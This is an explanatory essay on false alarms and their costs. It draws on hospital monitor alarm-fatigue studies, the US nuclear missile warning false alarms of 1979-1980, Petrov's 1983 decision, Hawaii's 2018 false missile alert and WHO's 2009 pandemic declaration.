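Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, assessed whether each of 2,445 alarms at a children's hospital was valid and whether it was actionable. An alarm was valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition. It was actionable if it was valid and staff treated the patient or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

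| Alarm type | Intensive care: valid | Intensive care: actionable | Ward: valid | Ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 82.7% | 38.6% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| Heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Breathing rate | 80.8% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 1.0% |
| All types | 75.6% | 12.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% |

A valid alarm that needs no action is still a false alarm if the goal is to detect patients who need help. It has a different remedy from a false alarm caused by a bad reading. On the ward, 87% of heart-rate alarms were correct and none of the 266 needed action, so wider limits would have removed many of them without missing anything in those sessions. Three-quarters of the ward's oxygen alarms came from bad readings, for example because a child had moved. A sensor that copes better with movement would help more there than a lower oxygen limit.

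Staff who stop responding to alarms can miss a real emergency. In the summer of 2010, a 60-year-old man with a head injury died after intensive care staff took an hour to respond to alarms for a racing heart and falling blood oxygen. The Joint Commission's alert described his case and counted 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. In 36 of the 98 events, someone had inappropriately turned alarm signals off. The alert named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. But hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warned against using the reports to draw conclusions about frequency or trends. The reports also can't show whether staff responded slowly because of earlier false alarms or because they were busy.

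### Timing nurses on video

Bonafide and colleagues tried to measure the effect directly. Between August 2012 and July 2013, they filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, for a total of 210 hours. They analysed 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared each response time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

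| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Ward: modelled response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The modelled response times rise steadily, but the raw times on the ward do not. The median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. The slowest responses were much slower in the busiest category, where a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest. The busiest category contained only 58 alarms, and a few children could account for most of them.

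The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, so they said only that the result was consistent with alarm fatigue. Causation could also run the other way, because a nurse occupied with another patient will respond late and will leave a loose sensor unfixed, which then keeps setting off alarms. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them.

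The team's next study was larger and did adjust for such factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the researchers recorded 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit between July 2014 and November 2015. Of 11,745 alarms, only 50 were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect it.

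Other factors did affect response time. Nurses reached the room in 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had previously had an alarm that needed intervention and 10.7 minutes otherwise. They were also faster when no family member was in the room to call for help (6.3 minutes against 11.7) and when they had only one patient (3.5 minutes against 10.6 for nurses with more than two). *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, gives an average response time of under one minute for actionable alarms alone. The nurses seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered, although an average over at most 50 alarms could not reveal an occasional disastrous mistake.

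The nurses could hardly have answered every alarm. There were 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of video, or about 21 per patient per hour, so a nurse with three such patients would hear more than one a minute. Some slow responses that look like disbelief may therefore be triage, and would continue even if the nurse had never heard a false alarm.

The larger study is strong evidence against a short-term effect at that hospital, but it provides little evidence about nurses who have grown used to false alarms over several years. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers suggested this chronic fatigue might matter more than recent exposure. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in half the time their colleagues took (4.4 minutes against 8.8), as we would expect if chronic fatigue slowed responses. But experienced nurses may also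 just be better at recognising harmless alarms, or have more to do. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which may reflect ordinary tiredness.

### Response matching, compliance and reliance

Laboratory experiments can separate distrust from workload, because the experimenter decides how many alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none. In an earlier dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task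 also changed response rates modestly.

Response matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of the alarms will answer about six of the true ones and ignore about 19. Under the cost-loss rule, the best policy is to answer every alarm if a 25% chance of a real event justifies the response, and none if it doesn't. The few students with very high or very low response rates were closer to this policy than the majority.

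Nurses clearly do better than random matching. If nurses on the Philadelphia unit had responded that way, they would have answered one alarm in 235 and missed almost every child who needed help. They used other evidence, such as the type of alarm and the child's recent history, to pick out the alarms that mattered. A worse alarm still makes this harder. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automation, cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm can outperform a person alone only when the alarm's false-positive rate is relatively low.

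In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people can depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. Missed alarms reduce reliance, because people learn that silence doesn't guarantee safety and start checking for themselves, as in the seasonal forecasting experiment.

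A nurse with four patients has to trust, while working in one room, that silence from the other three means those patients are stable. If a hospital widens its alarm limits and the monitors then miss several deteriorating patients, nurses may answer each alarm faster but spend more time walking round to check the other beds, and a count of alarms won't show either change.

### Wider limits, delays and fewer repeats

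Boston Medical Center's six-week trial, which Whalen and colleagues published in 2014, is the best-known attempt to reduce alarms. *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes what the unit changed. Staff lowered the limit for a slow heart rate from 50 beats per minute to 45 and raised the limit for a fast one from 120 to 130. They also replaced electrodes every 24 hours to reduce bad readings.

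The larger change was to how nurses responded. Many heart-rate alarms had been warnings that stopped on their own when the reading returned to normal. Nurses often waited for that to happen, so the cause remained and the same alarm kept sounding. The hospital turned some warnings into silent messages on the screen and raised others to "crisis" level, which required a nurse to come immediately. The nurse then had to treat the patient or, with a second nurse's agreement, adjust the limits to suit that patient, which took more work per alarm but removed the cause of later ones.

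Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, which is about one a minute. If the number of alarms that needed action stayed the same, their share of all alarms would have risen almost ninefold. Response matching predicts that staff would then be much more responsive, but ECRI's account gives no response times.

It reports no negative effect on patient safety, and the hospital later used the approach in nine other units. But six weeks is a short time to look for rare disasters. Suppose a unit normally had one alarm-related death every ten years, and the new limits doubled the risk. The unit would still have about a 98% chance of getting through a six-week trial without one. The doctors' judgment that slightly wider limits were safe is more reassuring than the absence of deaths.

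Other units have had less success. Medical Xpress (2017) reported on a project that cut alarms from cardiac monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators by over 70%, from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but did not improve response time. Response matching would explain this if the project removed true and false alarms in similar proportions, because each remaining alarm would be no more believable than before. Nurses might also have already been responding as fast as their other work allowed. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* describes a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit that added a ten-second delay to oxygen alarms and switched off several overlapping alarms for different patterns of early heartbeats. The unit also tightened some limits, including the one for early beats per minute.

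Delaying alarms can prevent a large share of them because most are short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, published in 2026, recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented all of those, leaving about 72,000. Staff would also have learned of every serious fall in oxygen 30 seconds later, which may be too long for a newborn. Small changes to alarm limits can also have large effects, because many patients' readings are close to the limits. Gross and colleagues estimated that raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 would cut heart-rate alarms by more than half.

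Recent reviews disagree somewhat about how well alarm-management programmes work. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, link programmes that combine several measures to fewer nonactionable alarms and safer monitoring. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications, only eight of them primary reports, and found no proof that combined programmes worked better than single measures. They also found little direct evidence on how well staff watched over patients afterwards or whether improvements lasted.

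Newer trials don't necessarily measure patient safety either. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) compared 62 intensive care nurses who received a reminder with 53 who did not. The researchers set out to measure how well the nurses managed alarms and how fatigued they were, not harm to patients.

### How hospitals choose their limits

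Two months after its 2013 alert, the Joint Commission made alarm management a National Patient Safety Goal, according to ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013). From January 2014, hospitals had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms. A second phase, covering policies for managing them, began in January 2016, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released*. In January 2026, the Joint Commission replaced the earlier goals with its *National Performance Goals* (2025), which added no new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

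The goals require hospitals to have a written policy on "clinically appropriate settings", when staff may change or disable an alarm, and who has the authority to do so. They set no heart rate or oxygen limits and no maximum for false alarms. Each hospital therefore chooses its own, usually by adopting defaults and letting clinicians adjust them. In the first Philadelphia study, doctors picked one of four ready-made profiles based on the patient's age, and nurses needed a doctor's order to change the limits. Boston's task force studied its own alarm records and asked doctors to approve the new limits. *Alarm Management Compendium* (Vockley, 2015) includes sample default settings for adults and children, so hospitals can also borrow from one another.

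Adjusting alarm limits for each patient should reduce false alarms without missing as many emergencies, because a heart rate that is worrying in one patient may be normal in another. However, these adjustments take time. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software to help nurses customise alarms, partly because alarm fatigue and competing demands may stop them from doing so.

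None of these hospitals is reported to have set its alarm limits to meet a stated false-positive rate. Boston's rule that every audible alarm should require action implies a false alarm ratio of zero, but the rule was a design principle for the settings, and ECRI reports only the total number of alarms. The National Weather Service, by comparison, publishes a goal for its false alarm ratio and its performance against that goal.

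To choose its false-positive rate deliberately, a hospital would also need to know how many emergencies each possible alarm limit would miss. That is difficult to learn from one ward. Only five of the alarms that Bonafide and colleagues classified in their first study were for critical heart rhythms, and all five were false.

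## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

No country has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles, so every alarm from its missile warning system has either been false or concerned a launch aimed somewhere else. The false alarm ratio would be 100% at any threshold, which makes it useless for choosing one. False alarms can also do far more harm here than in weather forecasting or medicine, because a president who believed one could start a nuclear war.

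### The ladder of conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A land-based Soviet missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner.

The satellites and the new Pave Paws coastal radars sent their data straight to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed the results to the other three.

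When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the command posts held a conference call. These calls had three levels, each with more senior people and stronger responses than the last.

| Conference | Who joined | What it could set in motion | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | Duty officers | Evaluation of the data | 3,703 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | Evaluation, and a decision on whether to go higher | 147 |
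| Threat Assessment Conference | Senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to help forces survive an attack | 4 |
| Missile Attack Conference | All senior officials, including the president | The president's decision on how to respond | 0 |

There were almost seven routine conferences a day. Some followed changes to the sensors' position or set-up, and others followed natural heat sources that resembled a rocket motor. Real launches also led to conferences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the Missile Display Conference as a routine response to foreign launches. Duty officers held about 37 conferences on possible threats for every Threat Assessment Conference, and nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference.

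The duty officer at SAC, which ran the bombers, had instructions to alert bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack without waiting for a conference, because aircraft on the ground would have only a few minutes to escape.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a more senior call, which would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it but did not, because no second radar confirmed the launch. The National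 Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

Two days later, Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) reported no evidence of a malfunction. A Soviet object falling out of orbit had come to seem a less likely explanation, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

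On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning computers, and the screens showed what looked like an all-out attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. In a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

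Brown wrote that the conference decided in under six minutes that the attack was not real, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Ten fighters took off during the alarm. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would command nuclear forces, also took off, without the president on board.

Accounts of the alarm disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. His account is probably the better evidence, because he had access to military records and wrote within two weeks of the alarm, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

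The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes a software test on NORAD's computers that somehow spread to the live display. Newspapers had instead blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds.

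The next Threat Assessment Conference was held in March 1980, after Soviet forces launched several missiles from near the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. One of them could have landed in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. By the time the conference began, SAC had changed its readiness and the emergency command aircraft had started to roll. Like many heart-rate alarms on a hospital ward, this alarm was valid but not actionable, because the sensors had correctly detected launches that threatened nobody.

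The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The test message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that this first happened on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody raised the alert.

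At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes SAC had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, 200 missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screens too. The duty officer there called a Missile Display Conference, and the screens soon showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

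By then, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered protective steps, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack.

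On 6 June, NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. NORAD had installed a program to catch the error, but it did not work in time, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists this as a fifth Threat Assessment Conference. That seems mistaken, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alarm, says officers kept the alarm below that level.

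The best-known story from these months is hard to date. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The 3 a.m. hour fits the June alarm, but Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the details may have changed in the retelling.

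### Why independent confirmation matters so much

The false alarms show why officers looked for a second sensor before believing the first. Suppose that the chance of an attack at any given reading is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 harmless readings. These are illustrative figures, not estimates for any real sensor. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by

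0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900.

That is a very large factor, but because attacks are so rare, the odds rise only from about one in a million to about one in 100. An officer who sees one alarm should put the chance of attack at about 1%. If a second, independent sensor also gives an alarm, the odds rise by another factor of 9,900, to about 98 to one, or about a 99% chance of attack.

This calculation works only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose each sensor's overall error rate is unchanged, but a tenth of its errors come from a shared fault that makes both sensors give a false alarm once in 100,000 readings. Without an attack, both sensors then give an alarm about once in 100,000 readings instead of once in 100 million, and the chance of attack after both alarms falls from 99% to about 9%. If every error were shared, the second alarm would add almost no information, and the chance would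 stay at about 1%.

| Evidence | Prior chance of attack: one in a million | Prior chance of attack: one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no reading yet from a second sensor | 1% | 50% |
| One alarm, second sensor working but silent | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two alarms, with independent errors | 99% | 99.99% |
| Two alarms, with a tenth of errors shared | 9% | 91% |

On 9 November, the simulated attack appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch, as Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. But all the screens displayed data from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. In June, the faulty chip also affected messages to several command posts, but it did so at random, so the posts' displays disagreed, which helped officers recognise the fault.

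Officers could rule out an attack because they had data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The satellites and radars were working and had detected no missiles, which in the example cuts the chance of attack a hundredfold. The warning system's designers had also chosen sensors that detect different things. A natural source of heat may cause false detections on several infrared satellites at once, but it does not produce a radar echo of a missile.

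The last column of the table shows the effect of a crisis. If political tension makes an attack a hundred times more likely before any alarm, the chance of attack after a single alarm is 50% instead of 1%. An officer would then have good reason to take an alarm from the same sensor much more seriously.

### Petrov's decision in September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a time of high tension between the Soviet Union and the United States. In June 1983, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, warned an American envoy that the two countries were approaching a "red line" of war through miscalculation (National Security Archive, 2013). On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A presidential advisory board later concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts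 a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and had not fully trusted the new satellite system. The usual explanation is that a satellite's sensors detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which resembled rocket exhaust.

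Petrov had to judge the alarm before he could get good independent evidence. Ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection was at first very weak evidence against an attack. The five reported launches were also weaker evidence than five independent alarms would have been, because the same sunlight could cause all of them.

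His reasoning was sensible, but it risked a missed alarm. An attacker who wanted to destroy the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have begun with only a few missiles. Petrov later said he had never been certain. The account depends heavily on his own recollections, which became public years later. It does not establish that his superiors would have launched if he had reported a real attack, and they could still have checked the radars.

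### How many false alarms were acceptable

None of the officials who investigated the American alarms is known to have set an acceptable rate of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without swamping the system in irrelevant data. They called this balance "a continuing problem" but did not say how many false alarms would be too many. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false indications caused by its own equipment, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

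The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in effect proposed a false alarm rate of zero when he wrote to Carter after the November alarm that there should be "no errors in such matters". No warning system can meet that standard without missing real attacks. According to Time, Brown instead accepted that the automated parts of the system might produce misleading indications "from time to time", and said there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of them.

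In practice, officials tolerated many false alarms when the response was easy to carry out and reverse, but very few when it was not. The cost-loss rule supports this. A call between duty officers takes almost no effort, so it is worth making even if an attack is extremely unlikely. Starting a bomber's engines takes more effort but can save the aircraft, and crews can switch the engines off again. A decision to launch missiles cannot be reversed, so it needs far stronger evidence. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence let officials use sensitive sensors without treating every reading as an attack.

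But even minor precautions can alarm the other side. Soviet forces might have noticed American bombers preparing for take-off and raised their own alert, which American sensors could then have detected. When journalists asked a Pentagon official about such a chain reaction, he said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Diplomacy did not help much. The American reply to Brezhnev called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, considered gratuitously insulting.

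Brown also worried about the cry-wolf effect. He told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Shulman thought that false alerts were already common enough to have made people complacent. Hart and Goldwater were concerned that officers who were good at dismissing erroneous data might not react properly to a real attack if stray data preceded it. The documents contain only opinions about this risk, whereas the studies of nurses measured it.

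### Repairs, and the false alarms that followed

After June 1980, NORAD changed its equipment and procedures rather than making the sensors less sensitive. The message that tested the lines no longer looked like an attack warning. New software traced each message to check that the output matched the input, and a new display let NORAD see for the first time what it was sending to the other command posts. Permanent voice circuits let officers compare their screens. NORAD also spent $16 million building the separate test facility it had wanted before the November alarm.

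These changes could reduce false alarms without making missed ones more likely, because they gave officers better information. SAC also raised its threshold for acting on a warning. According to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, SAC would no longer prepare its forces until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or SAC received data directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater say the new instruction applied under most conditions. It would probably have prevented SAC's responses to the faulty chip, because neither NORAD nor the sensors showed an attack. In a real attack, however, it would delay the bombers, which might have only a few minutes to escape a submarine's missiles.

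Bowsher (1985), who headed the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier failures but that "false events have not stopped". He did not say how many there had been. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alert measures. If so, NORAD's changes may have worked better at stopping false warnings from causing a response than at preventing them.

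The command posts' computers still processed the same data differently. About half of the differences the Air Force had identified in 1980 remained in 1985. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) warned that the command posts could therefore disagree about an attack and cause momentary confusion. The planned solution was a standard system for all four, which would remove such disagreements, but an error in the shared software could affect every command post at once.

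The replacement was also slow. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was operational. The Air Force had planned to finish in 1987 but still needed at least another five years and $535 million.

### How close the false alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. The computers had failed, but people had recognised the error and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown drew much the same lesson from the November alarm. There is good evidence for their view. Officers identified each false attack within minutes, and nobody called the conference that would have brought in the president.

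Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, disagrees. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 collection, he argues that the false warnings resulted from serious faults in how the command system was organised and designed, and that officials avoided admitting this by blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. He also argues that the outcomes might have been worse if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

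The history of the repairs supports Sagan. NORAD was denied a test computer before the November alarm. In March 1980, its commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent another such incident. Three more false alarms, with a different cause, followed within three months. A fix made after the 3 June alarm failed on 6 June. Bowsher later said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", though he did not say that these would have included a nuclear launch.

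The good outcomes are also weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem. Even if officers correctly ended all four Threat Assessment Conferences, the chance of a wrong decision could still be as high as about 53%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Officers declared no attack in any of the 147 conferences on possible threats, which lowers the limit to about 2%, but most of those were probably much easier to judge than the alarm of 9 November. None of the American alarms happened during a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, when officers would have had more reason to believe them.

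In a 2013 paper in *Science & Global Security*, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled how often serious false alarms occur and how likely leaders would be to launch in response. Their estimates of the annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia range from a small fraction of 1% to several percent.

A simpler calculation shows why the range is so wide. Four Threat Assessment Conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. At that rate, the chance of war over 40 years would be about 10% if one conference in 1,000 led to war, and about 1% if one in 10,000 did. Nobody can measure how often a conference would end in war, and it surely varies with political tension and with how quickly leaders plan to launch. Blair argued that planning to launch while under attack, an option that became part of American war plans in the late 1970s, had weakened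 the requirement to confirm an attack first.

### A false alarm for the public in Hawaii

The officers who handled the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check other sensors, but the public in Hawaii could not when it received a false warning in 2018. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January, the state's emergency management agency sent an alert to mobile phones in which it warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter and said that this was not a drill. No sensor had detected a missile. An employee had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, and the agency did not require a second person to approve the alert. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

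The agency also sent the warning to television and radio stations, so someone who turned on a television to confirm the message might have seen the same mistake repeated. This was another shared fault, because both channels depended on one employee's judgment. Calling someone with access to military warning data would have been a better check, but most people didn't know anyone who had it.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later studied tweets from that morning. During the alert, people shared the warning and tried to find out whether it was real. After the correction, some complained that they had not known what to do, and others expressed mistrust of the authorities. The mistrust is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but people who tweet are not representative of the public.

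After the false alert, the agency began to require two people to approve a warning and prepared a correction message in advance. A second person can catch a colleague's slip, but both may make the same mistake if they listen to the same confusing exercise message. The second person is therefore a much better safeguard if they check the warning with the military separately.

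## The 2009 influenza pandemic declaration and the backlash against it

Officers could usually check a missile warning within minutes, but health officials may need months to learn how dangerous a new influenza virus is. Manufacturers need about as long to produce a vaccine, so governments have to order it before they know whether they need it. In 1976, after a swine influenza virus killed a soldier and infected about 200 other people at Fort Dix, New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole United States. The virus never spread beyond the base, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

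Health officials still remembered this false alarm in April 2009, when another swine influenza virus appeared in Mexico and California. This virus spread around the world but killed far fewer people than they had feared. By then, the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared a pandemic and governments had bought vaccine they never used. Critics accused WHO of raising the alarm to benefit drug companies. WHO convened a committee of outside experts to review what had happened, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the best-known study of the 1976 programme. In that study, he and political scientist Richard Neustadt had warned that expert panels tend towards groupthink and overselling.

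### A scale that measured only spread

The committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (World Health Organization, 2011), describes the six-phase scale WHO was using.

| Phase | What had to happen | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | An animal virus causes at most sporadic cases or small clusters in people | Countries write and rehearse their plans |
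| 4 | The virus passes between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Rapid containment where it appeared |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans, and others get ready |
| 6 | Sustained community outbreaks in a country of a second WHO region as well | As for phase 5 |

The threshold for phase 6 depended partly on the borders of WHO's six regions. A virus that spread from Mexico to Argentina would stay in one region, while one that spread from Spain to Morocco would enter a second. The scale did not depend on how ill people became, so a virus that gave everyone a mild cold could have reached phase 6.

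This was understandable, because officials had spent a decade preparing for a different virus. H5N1 avian influenza killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. If it had begun to spread, nobody would have needed a separate measure of severity. The 2009 virus clearly spread well, but officials did not know how severe it was.

### From the first alarm to phase 6

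On 23 April 2009, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that patients in Mexico and two children in California had the same new H1N1 virus. Two days later, WHO's Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, met by telephone. On its advice, Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, which bind 194 countries. WHO's pandemic phases were a separate alarm, and for the moment WHO stayed at phase 3.

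WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 on 29 April. Phase 4 was meant to start rapid containment, in which health workers would use antiviral drugs and quarantine to stamp out the virus where it first appeared. Planners thought they would have at most three weeks to do this. But by 27 April, five countries had confirmed cases, and the Emergency Committee recommended phase 4 at the same meeting where it advised that containment was impossible. As a trigger for containment, phase 4 was a missed alarm, because WHO declared it too late.

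WHO took another six weeks to reach phase 6. By 18 May, Japan had reported 129 confirmed cases, Spain 103 and the United Kingdom 102, but WHO was waiting for undeniable evidence of sustained spread in communities outside the Americas. It also considered adding a measure of severity to the scale but decided this would be too complex. On 11 June, when more than 70 countries had reported cases, the Emergency Committee unanimously recommended phase 6, and Chan announced that the pandemic had begun.

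Much of the response was under way before WHO declared phase 6. After declaring phase 5, WHO had started sending three million courses of the antiviral drug oseltamivir to Mexico and 71 low-income countries, and by late May it had defined the characteristics of the virus that a vaccine would need to match. The guidance listed the same actions for phases 5 and 6. The main new effect of phase 6 was to trigger advance-purchase agreements that some governments had signed with vaccine makers. A declaration based on the virus's spread therefore committed these governments to buying vaccine, whose value depended heavily on how severe the disease was.

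Other responses went against WHO's consistent advice not to close borders or restrict trade. Some countries cancelled flights to Mexico, several banned pork from North America, and one ordered a cull of all its pigs, although nobody was catching the virus from pork.

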